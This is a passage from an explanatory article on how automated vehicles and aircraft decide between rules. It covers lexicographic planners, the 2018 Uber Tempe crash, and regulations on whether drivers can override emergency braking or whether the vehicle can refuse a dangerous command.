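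Engineers also cannot convert the ranking into a single score when the quantities are continuous, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Each possible value of the top rule would need a separate stretch of the number line to hold the values of the lower rule, and the number line cannot fit that many separate stretches.

Halder and colleagues get round this by rounding each violation to one of a few levels. Their planner, published in April 2026, describes rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually make progress". It packs the levels into one whole number:

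S = Σ cᵢ × 2^Bᵢ

Here cᵢ is the violation level of rule i, and Bᵢ is the number of binary digits needed for all the lower rules together. If discomfort has levels 0 to 7, it needs three digits, so one level of clearance violation is worth 2³ = 8. Plan A scores 0 × 8 + 6 = 6 and Plan B scores 1 × 8 + 1 = 9. Plan A wins, as it should, because discomfort can add at most 7 to a score, which is less than one level of clearance violation.

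The researchers illustrate the method with a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. A path that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane scores 5, one that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores 20, and one that hits the vehicle scores 48. The car takes the lowest-scoring path, which crosses the lane boundary, and an engineer can tell from the score which rule the car broke.

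If two plans break the top rule by slightly different amounts, rounding can put them at the same level, and a lower rule can then rank the worse plan first. Halder and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 random problems, each with eight rules and a very simple moving system in place of a car. The error shrank as they added levels. With 40 or more levels in total, dividing them evenly between the rules worked better than giving extra levels to the important ones. Their solver tries a few hundred random variations of a plan in each of 20 rounds, so it can miss the best plan even when the score ranks every plan correctly.

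Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Descent*, deal with another weakness. A solver that handles one rule at a time may settle on a poor plan for the top rule, which the later steps cannot undo. Their method keeps every rule in a weighted sum but changes the weights as the solver works:

F(x, k) = g₀(k)r₀(x) + g₁(k)r₁(x) + …, where gᵢ₊₁(k)/gᵢ(k) → 0 as k grows

Here k counts the rounds of weight changes and r₀ is the most important rule. In the example with the van, the sum ranks Plan B higher until clearance weighs 125 times as much as discomfort, and Plan A higher from then on. The sum eventually ranks any two plans correctly, but no single round is late enough for all pairs. The researchers proved that the solver approaches points where no small change to the plan would improve the top rule. The one-rule-at-a-time method has the same guarantee, and neither method is guaranteed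 to find the best plan overall.

The researchers also tested both methods on 150 Waymo scenarios with five rules, none of them about comfort: avoiding collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, obeying the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. The methods tied in 117 scenarios. In two of the others, the car drove off the road and stopped when using the one-rule-at-a-time method. The researchers then built 15 variants of a harder scene, in which a jam fills the car's lane and another vehicle cuts in and brakes. The car should change lanes, because arriving on time outranks keeping to the lane. With Lexicographic Descent, it changed lanes in 14 variants and outperformed the other method in 13. With the other method, it stayed in the jam every time.

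Yet its average violation of the collision rule in the jam was higher, at 0.0038 compared with 0.00006. The rule also covers clearance, so a violation is not necessarily a crash. Most of the excess probably comes from the two variants that went badly. In one of them, another vehicle pushed the car onto the hard shoulder. The weights may also have contributed. The solver ran for 480 steps per plan, and by that point the published schedule gives each rule only about 2.2 times the weight of the next. The ranking becomes strict only as the number of steps grows without limit, and a car has time for relatively few. The researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, not equal computing time, so the test does not show whether either could run fast enough in a moving car.

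### Rulebooks

Real vehicles have to follow dozens of rules, and nobody has agreed on a complete order for them. Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019 to handle this, and by 2021 other researchers had combined them with methods for controlling a vehicle. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. A plan gets a number for each rule, which is zero if the plan obeys the rule and grows with the violation. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

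With a full order, this is the same as lexicographic ranking. Plan A is less comfortable than Plan B but does better on clearance, which ranks higher, so Plan A is preferable.

A partial order leaves some rules unranked against each other. Suppose collision avoidance ranks above both gentle braking and lane keeping, but neither of those ranks above the other. A fallen branch blocks part of the lane. The car can brake hard and stay in its lane, or brake gently and cross into an empty one. Neither plan is better under the rulebook, so the software needs some other way to choose. Halder and colleagues count this as a drawback, but engineers can see from it exactly which questions they have not answered, and a passenger's preference could settle some of them without weakening a safety rule.

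Either kind of rulebook guarantees only that the car will reject a plan if the solver finds a better one under the stated order. The car will follow that order even if it is wrong.

### A separate emergency layer

Many designers don't rely on the planner alone. They add a simpler system that watches for an imminent collision and ignores comfort altogether. In its most basic form it follows one rule:

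if v²/(2d) > a_trigger, brake at a_max; otherwise, follow the planner

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on a stationary obstacle and d is the distance to it, so v²/(2d) is the steady braking needed to stop in time. With a trigger of 5 m/s², a car at 50 km/h would start emergency braking 19 metres from the obstacle, as calculated earlier. The rule would normally not interfere with Plan A or Plan B, since both stop short of the van. Once the trigger fires, no weight on comfort can hold back the brakes, but the car is not guaranteed to stop in time because the rule brakes only when the situation is already serious.

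Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the familiar example. A related layer, called a safety filter, makes the smallest correction it can to a command, including one from a human. Halder and colleagues use their minimum-violation planner only after other methods fail. An ordinary planner first looks for a path that breaks no rules. If it fails, a repair step may try to fix the path. If there is still no rule-compliant path, the minimum-violation planner chooses which rules to break. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks rules on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

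An extra layer is most useful when it has its own sensors and software, because it can then catch the main system's errors. But the two systems may send conflicting commands to the same brakes, so the vehicle needs a rule for which command takes priority.

### Ranking what the sensors report

Methods that rank collision avoidance above comfort compare plans by their predicted violations, which depend on what the sensors and software have detected. If the system has not detected that a pedestrian is about to cross, a comfortable plan that drives into her has a predicted clearance violation of zero, and even the strictest ranking will choose it.

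False detections can make a car brake unnecessarily, and a strict ranking makes this worse. If avoiding a collision always outranks comfort, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shadow is a pedestrian justifies hard braking. The car would brake constantly, and drivers behind would run into it. Designers therefore make the software wait until a detection has persisted or passed a confidence threshold, or they limit how sharply the car may respond. These measures can prevent or delay braking even when collision avoidance ranks first.

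Waiting to brake can turn a safe stop into a collision. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, hard braking stopped the car 10 metres short of the pedestrian. If the software waits one second and then brakes equally hard, the car hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. The Waymo tests leave this problem out. Hajieghrary and colleagues, for instance, used a simulator that gives the planner the true position of everything around it.

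### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, built a one-second wait into its test cars. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the full account.

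The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. A human operator sat in the driver's seat, instructed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She could take over at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked as hard as the braking and jerk limits allowed, provided that this could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually,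 rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. It had some reason to worry about traffic behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber. That figure does not show how many of the Ubers had braked needlessly.

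NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, still assumed to be stationary |
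| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, assumed to be stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
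| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering round her was no longer possible; action suppression began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ended; the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel, which disengaged the system |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Before the impact, the car had slowed mainly for a right turn that the software had already planned at the next junction.

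For about four seconds, the ranking of safety over comfort made no difference because the software detected no conflict. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they met people crossing this way.

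The suppression then took up one of the last 1.2 seconds, during which the car covered about 19 metres. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within both caps would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car was less than 1.4 seconds from Herzberg. With the jerk cap at 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph by the same calculation. Police tests on the same road measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², so the tyres could have supported harder braking than the 7 m/s² cap allowed.

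The Volvo came with factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), both able to detect pedestrians, but Uber's design switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not choose between competing commands. The NTSB points out that Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, because it braked less hard and only when it could prevent the collision entirely.

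Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements to estimate what the factory system would have done. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. The car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the pedestrian function's limit, so the simulation probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

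With the AEB off and the braking suppressed, avoiding the crash depended on the operator overriding the system. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The system alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars.

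The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are inevitable. It objected that Uber did this after removing other safeguards, in a system that also would not brake just to make a crash less severe.

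Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, with several changes:

- It removed action suppression, after first shortening it in stages.
- The car now brakes as hard as its cap allows even if it can only reduce the force of the impact, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and AEB stay on while Uber's system drives. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed which system takes priority in which circumstances.
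- The software keeps an object's history when it reclassifies it, and allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. Most of the improvement came from recognising her and predicting her path earlier. Ordinary braking is enough to stop the car at that distance, so the caps on braking hardly matter.

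Uber also reported that hard braking from false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. A needless stop at that speed is much less dangerous to the traffic behind than one at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had originally considered the delay worthwhile.

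## The case for letting the driver override at any time

In the Tempe crash, the software misread Elaine Herzberg's movements, and only the operator in the driver's seat could have corrected it. People who want drivers to be able to override at any time argue that such mistakes can happen because the software relies on sensor data, and somebody watching the road can sometimes see that the data is wrong.

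The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since May 2023. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article for American truckers, reports 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails along bends set off their automatic emergency braking (AEB). These complaints cannot establish how often AEB is wrong. However, a driver would recognise a shadow or a guardrail at a glance, and may also have seen a lorry close behind in the mirror while AEB monitors the road ahead.

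The second argument concerns responsibility. In its regulation on Level 2 assistance, UNECE accepts that a system may not recognise some conditions or follow every country's traffic rules. UNECE relies on the driver, who stays responsible, to make up for these limits. But drivers can do so only if the car carries out their corrections.

Suppose a car brakes for a shadow and keeps braking when the driver presses the accelerator, and a van hits it from behind. If the driver is legally in charge, they may have to answer for a stop they tried to prevent. The law can avoid this unfairness by letting the driver override the car or by making someone else responsible, such as the manufacturer. The argument for override is therefore strongest for AEB and Level 2 assistance, and weaker for a Level 3 system while it does all the driving.

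Transport Canada, the federal transport department, similarly tells the public that AEB systems "don't replace your attention and judgement" and that drivers can override the braking, for example by turning the steering wheel.

Carmakers also had a commercial motive. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking*, written around the time of the 2013 Frankfurt Motor Show, describes them as reluctant to override a driver's instincts. Harald Barth, a marketing manager at the parts supplier Valeo, said one reason was to win drivers' trust. But the German motoring club ADAC marked down a BMW 5 Series for such caution, because the car braked only partially after warning the driver.

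### What the law guarantees

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that sets common rules for its member countries, made this principle law decades before cars could brake automatically. Under Article 8, "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". By 2013 people had begun to question whether modern driver assistance was compatible with this rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* records that OICA, the carmakers' association, proposed new wording.

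An amendment that took effect in March 2016 added a paragraph to Article 8. A system that influences how a vehicle is driven now complies if it meets the UN's technical regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

The override condition in Article 8 is only a fallback and does not give drivers a general right to override. A system that meets the UN regulations satisfies Article 8 even if the driver cannot override it. What a driver can override therefore depends on the technical regulation for each system, which the UN can change without amending the treaty.

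A later amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and laws of the country where it is driving. Such a vehicle may have no driver to override the system. The United States is not a party to the Convention.

For Level 2 assistance, paragraph 5.1.4 of UNECE's Regulation 171 requires a means to "safely override or deactivate the system at any time". Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 5 kg bag. The manufacturer must also explain to drivers how to override each feature. Drivers can safely override the system at any time only if its own actions stay manageable, which the regulation's controllability rules require.

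### Cancelling emergency braking

UNECE's Regulation 152 lets a driver interrupt automatic emergency braking (AEB), and gives kick-down and operating the direction indicator as examples of how. Each carmaker chooses which actions interrupt the braking and lists them for the laboratory that tests the car for approval, so the method varies between models.

The accelerator is the obvious control to use when the road ahead is clear, and sharp steering suits a driver who has decided to go around something.

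The United States restricts the off switch that Regulation 152 allows. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024) created the standard FMVSS 127, which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, these vehicles must avoid all contact with the vehicle or dummy pedestrian ahead. Carmakers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in certain cases involving law enforcement. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may turn it off as a side effect.

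This ban does not cover the pedals. In NHTSA's tests with a stopped car ahead, the tester releases the accelerator, so a car can pass the tests regardless of how it responds to a driver who keeps the accelerator pressed.

Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members include General Motors and Toyota, asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB). They said AEB can be a nuisance or a danger in situations such as parades, racetracks, off-road driving and support cars at cycle races. A roof-mounted kayak that overhangs the windscreen might also trigger the sensors.

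Volkswagen added data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe that met Regulation 152. Drivers had turned AEB off on fewer than 0.005% of more than 12 million trips, or roughly 600 trips. Only 0.2% of the cars, about 60, had AEB turned off more than ten times, which suggests that a few dozen cars accounted for most of these cases. The carmakers took this as evidence that a switch does little harm, but it is equally good evidence that few drivers want one.

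NHTSA rejected the request in November 2024, in a notice with the same title as the rule. The agency said that a well-designed system would detect a kayak and turn itself off, and that the existing exceptions were broad enough to cover many of the other cases. It also doubted that European data could predict how Americans would behave.

The carmakers' best example is the cycle race, where a support car has to stay close to the riders for hours. If AEB keeps braking for the riders, a driver who must repeatedly stamp on the accelerator to override it is probably more dangerous than one who turned AEB off at the start.

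NHTSA requires two tests for false activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB). The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 25 mm thick, like those that cover trenches at roadworks, and in a separate test it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. In either test, AEB may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. NHTSA acknowledged that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and that it could not test every circumstance. It expects carmakers to prevent the remaining errors, and it may treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. A recall can protect drivers later, but when a car brakes for no reason, its driver can respond only with the pedals and the steering wheel.

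Carmakers do not have to comply with FMVSS 127 yet, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives the new deadlines as 1 September 2031 for major carmakers and a year later for small ones. The other changes it lists concern test speeds and malfunction checks, not the ban on an off switch. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA cited test results in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

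The 2029 deadline still stands until NHTSA adopts the change, despite FenderBender's headline. The Alliance sued in January 2025 to block the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*), and it was still open in late November 2026 (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, argues that without substantial changes the standard will make cars with AEB unpredictable and erratic to drive. If he is right, American drivers will need the accelerator override more often.

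### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have asked what kind of control a person needs over a machine in order to be responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
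- **Tracing:** for anything the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it is capable of, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A driver who cancels emergency braking because the obstacle is a harmless steel plate meets both conditions. The car stops braking because the driver has a good reason to keep going, and the driver knows what the pedal does and can answer for pressing it. If the car ignored the pedal, it would fail the tracking condition, because the driver's reason would not affect what the car did.

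The Paris taxi fails the tracking condition. The driver wanted to stop, but the car sped up because it responded to the position of his foot, which did not match his intention. Tracing cannot lead to him either, since he did not know he was pressing the accelerator. It might lead to Tesla's engineers, who set the thresholds and could have foreseen that somebody would press the wrong pedal.

The theory therefore supports an override when the driver's input expresses a reason. It does not require that someone be able to intervene at every moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person at the controls is not enough for meaningful control. A car that refused to accelerate into a cyclist might track its driver's reasons better than one that obeyed, since almost every driver has a strong reason not to kill anyone. To justify an override at any time, supporters of the theory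 must also claim that drivers in an emergency can judge what to do better than engineers could have judged in advance.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the flight computers of an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet forced its nose down against its pilots' wishes. The plane, Qantas Flight 72, was carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the event to one of the three units that supply the computers with flight data. The unit had begun to send false readings, probably because it was labelling one measurement as another.

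Some of the false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too high, so the computers lower the nose when the angle approaches the limit, even if the pilot is pulling it up. To filter out bad data, the computers responded to a sudden spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepting new readings. If another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as real.

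On the Airbus A330 VH-QPA, protective software stayed active after the autopilot disconnected, just as AEB was active in the Paris taxi with Tesla's Autopilot off. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records that the autopilot disconnected two minutes before the aircraft pitched down. The crew were still assessing the fault messages when the nose dropped to about 8.4 degrees below level and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The captain pulled back on his sidestick and later said that this seemed to have no effect at first.

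The event injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. It supports allowing an override because the computers were wrong and the pilots could not immediately override them. The manufacturer of the data unit later improved its ability to detect such failures, which shows the risk of relying on a system to diagnose itself. Toyota raised a related concern about FMVSS 127, warning NHTSA that a misaligned sensor could cause false braking if AEB stayed on. NHTSA allows AEB to turn itself off when it detects a malfunction, but if it misses the malfunction, only the driver can intervene.

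But an override would probably not have prevented most of the injuries. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the command lasted less than two seconds, yet threw almost all the unrestrained occupants to the ceiling. The pilots could hardly have recognised the error and cancelled the command in that time. An override might have prevented a second, milder pitch-down nearly three minutes later, if the crew had worked out which protection to disable.

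The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other case in which this flaw had caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The bureau reported that Airbus redesigned the software filter and that all of Qantas's A330s had an interim fix by November 2009. A protection that goes wrong so rarely may well prevent more harm than it causes, even if pilots cannot override it. The case for an override is stronger in cars to the extent that automatic emergency braking is less reliable than the aircraft's protection.

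### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

The main objection to an override at any time is that people can press a pedal without meaning to override the system. The Paris driver cancelled the emergency braking while he was trying to stop. IEEE Spectrum cites two early studies of AEB that found people do not always respond well when automation takes over from them. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal, and Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a passenger could press a brake pedal by accident.

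Supporters of the override can reply that thresholds filter out accidental presses. Tesla's requirement for a deep press, for example, can screen out a foot that slips forward as the car slows. It is much less effective against panic, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake pushes hard. Raising the threshold would reject some hesitant but deliberate presses while still accepting the panicked ones.

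Requiring a longer press has the same weakness, and it also delays the override. A car braking at 5 m/s² loses another 9 km/h if it waits half a second before accepting the driver's input. At 9 m/s² it loses 16 km/h, which could be enough to cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. A half-second wait also wouldn't have stopped the Paris driver, who kept his foot down.

A better filter would look for an action that a confused driver is unlikely to take. A driver is unlikely to mistake the direction indicator for the brake, so it is a safer signal than kick-down, although few drivers would think of using it while their car was braking hard. The software could also consider what the driver's foot did beforehand. Pressing further on an accelerator already in use may more often be deliberate than lifting off and then stamping on it. Carmakers would need to study why drivers override to find out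 whether these patterns distinguish deliberate overrides from mistakes.

Some cars already cut power when their software detects a probable pedal error. That could have saved the cyclist in Paris, but only by overriding the driver's command.

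## The case for letting the vehicle refuse a dangerous command

The cyclist in Paris might have lived if the taxi had rejected the driver's pedal input. Some engineers argue that a vehicle should be able to reduce or reject a human command that would cause a crash within moments.

Atkins argued in 2009 that automation should take over from the human when the risk becomes "grave", and only to return the vehicle to a safe state. Operator error is a leading cause of vehicle accidents, but people can also handle situations that automation isn't prepared for, so Atkins leaves the human in charge until then. The automation has to monitor the vehicle continually, predict near-term risk, work out how to reduce it, and warn the human if there is time. It should act just before the risk crosses the "grave" threshold.

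In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues describe a car that can override a person who is driving manually, but only if it detects an imminent accident and has a way to avoid it. This keeps refusals rare, but it also rules out some useful interventions. The NTSB criticised Uber for putting a similar condition on braking, since hard braking that comes too late to prevent a crash can still make it less severe.

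### The last second

Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 km/h, 10 metres from a pedestrian, and presses the accelerator instead of the brake. If the car speeds up at 4 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 44 km/h in just under a second. The driver has hardly any time to notice the mistake and may panic and press harder.

Software can check many times a second whether the car could still stop in time if it obeyed the driver for a moment longer. The car can stop in time as long as the pedestrian is farther away than its stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², the software can let the driver accelerate for about 0.4 seconds. By then the car is travelling at 36 km/h and needs all of the remaining 6.2 metres to stop, so the software must cut the power and brake. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so in practice the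 software would have to act sooner.

A safety filter obeys each command until the last point at which the car can still avoid a crash. That point is harder to calculate when other people are moving. In *Design of driver-assist systems under probabilistic safety specifications near stop signs*, Forghani, McNew and colleagues treat both the surrounding vehicles and the driver's response to a warning as uncertain. They design a system that warns or overrides the driver to prevent collisions with a guaranteed probability. Guaranteeing a higher probability generally requires intervening earlier, which means overriding more drivers who were about to brake anyway.

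### What Regulation 157 allows

UNECE already permits some refusals in its rules for Level 3 lane keeping. The main clauses in the 2023 text of Regulation 157 are:

| Paragraph | What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3.2 | Brakes harder than the system | The driver's braking overrides the system's speed control |
| 6.3.3 | Presses the accelerator | This may override the speed control, but the system must still meet the regulation |
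| 6.3.6 | Makes any input that would cause an imminent collision risk | The system may reduce or suppress the input |
| 6.2.5.3 | Tries to deactivate the system during an emergency manoeuvre | The system may delay deactivation until the risk has gone |

Paragraph 6.3.6 covers a driver who wakes suddenly and pulls the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. It applies only when the driver's input creates the danger. If the car is already braking for a stopped lorry and the driver presses the accelerator, paragraph 6.3.3 is more relevant. UNECE requires an emergency manoeuvre whenever a collision is imminent, so the system would breach that requirement if it let the accelerator cancel the manoeuvre.

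A driver holding the wheel can normally deactivate the system by overriding it with the accelerator, but paragraph 6.2.5.3 lets the carmaker delay this. A carmaker could therefore design a Level 3 car's emergency braking so that, unlike the AEB in the Paris taxi, it cannot be cancelled with the accelerator.

Paragraph 6.3.6 also takes precedence over 6.3.2, which appears to let harder braking by the driver override the system every time. Read literally, UNECE's definition of an imminent collision risk could include being hit from behind, since braking below 5 m/s² may not prevent that either. A carmaker might then argue that the vehicle should soften the braking when a driver stops needlessly in front of a lorry. The carmaker would need very good evidence from the rear sensors, because the driver may be braking for something the system has missed.

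All these refusals are optional, so two approved cars could respond differently to the same press of a pedal. Any press on the accelerator or brake above a set threshold immediately starts a request for the driver to take over, even if the car has suppressed the pedal's effect.

The introduction to the regulation states that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". This contradicts paragraphs 6.3.6 and 6.2.5.3, which allow the system to withhold an override when a collision is imminent. The numbered paragraphs matter more in practice, because a car qualifies for approval by meeting paragraphs 5 to 9. But a driver who relied on the introduction would wrongly count on being able to override the system just before a collision, when an override matters most.

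### Commands that cars already reshape

Cars have modified drivers' commands for decades. If a driver brakes so hard that a wheel locks, the tyre slides, loses most of its ability to steer and usually grips less. Engineers measure this as slip:

s = (v − ωr)/v

Here v is the car's speed, ω is how fast the wheel is turning and r is the wheel's radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked one has a slip of 1. Tyres typically grip best at about 0.1 to 0.2. When slip grows too large, anti-lock brakes release and reapply brake pressure several times a second, however hard the driver presses the pedal.

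Stability control compares how fast the car is rotating with how fast the driver is steering it to rotate. A car going round a bend of radius R at speed v should rotate at v/R, which is about 11 degrees per second at 72 km/h when the radius is 100 metres. If it is rotating much faster, the rear is sliding out. The software then brakes individual wheels, usually the outer front one first, and may cut engine power while the driver is still accelerating. UNECE requires stability control to stay on when a driver switches off Level 3 lane keeping.

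Systems such as anti-lock brakes are weak precedents for letting a vehicle refuse a command. A driver who stamps on the brake wants to stop, and anti-lock brakes help the car stop under control. These systems also rely on measurements of the car's own motion, so they don't need to recognise a pedestrian or predict where one will go.

### Pedal-error control

Pedal-error control is a better precedent because it rejects the driver's pedal input. According to EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, these systems can warn the driver, reduce or suppress power, apply the brakes and hold the car once it has stopped. They focus on abnormal acceleration from low speed, such as a car lurching from a parking space towards a shop window.

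UN Regulation No. 175, Acceleration Control for Pedal Error, sets common rules for approving systems that control acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The United Nations (2024) lists its date as 13 November 2024 and its entry into force as 23 June 2025. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* explains that Japan proposed it because older drivers there are eight times as likely as other generations to make this mistake. The regulation covers only automatic passenger vehicles. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors involved automatics. The clutch may help in manual cars, since pressing it disconnects the engine.

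Countries did not have to require the system from the UN start date. Japan's transport ministry decided in late 2024 to make it compulsory on new domestic models with automatic transmission from September 2028, and on imported ones a year later.

The rules are still developing. EVKX reports that amendments in 2025 widened the regulation's scope. This matters because a system designed for parking spaces might not have helped in Paris, where the taxi was already moving along the street. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* also lists papers from 2026 for a separate global technical regulation, including an analysis of Korean cases, Canadian tests and a plan for a driving simulator experiment.

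A driver may also have a good reason to override the car. If it has stopped on a level crossing and the barrier comes down in front of it, driving through the barrier is the right choice. A carmaker that lets the driver cancel pedal-error control can't treat a harder press as the signal to cancel, because a confused driver presses harder too. It could require the driver to release the pedal and press again, although some panicking drivers may do this by accident. A separate button would be more reliable but harder to find with a train coming.

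### Hard limits on Airbus airliners

The Airbus A320 has flown with hard limits on pilot commands since it entered service in 1988. In the normal mode of its flight controls, the sidestick sends the pilot's commands to computers, which keep the aircraft within fixed bounds. They limit it to 2.5 g with the flaps up and to 67 degrees of bank, however far the pilot pushes the stick. The two limits are related, because a level turn at bank angle φ produces a load of 1/cos φ g, which is about 2.5 g at 67 degrees. The computers also stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wing stalls.

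These limits can help a pilot who needs to manoeuvre hard. A crew trying to clear a mountain can pull the stick fully back and get close to the wing's maximum lift without judging how near the aircraft is to a stall. On Boeing aircraft, by contrast, a pilot can override the limits by applying enough force.

Airbus's limits mostly guard against dangers from the aircraft's own motion, as stability control does in a car. They do not prevent a pilot from flying a stable aircraft into a hillside.

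### Automatic ground collision avoidance

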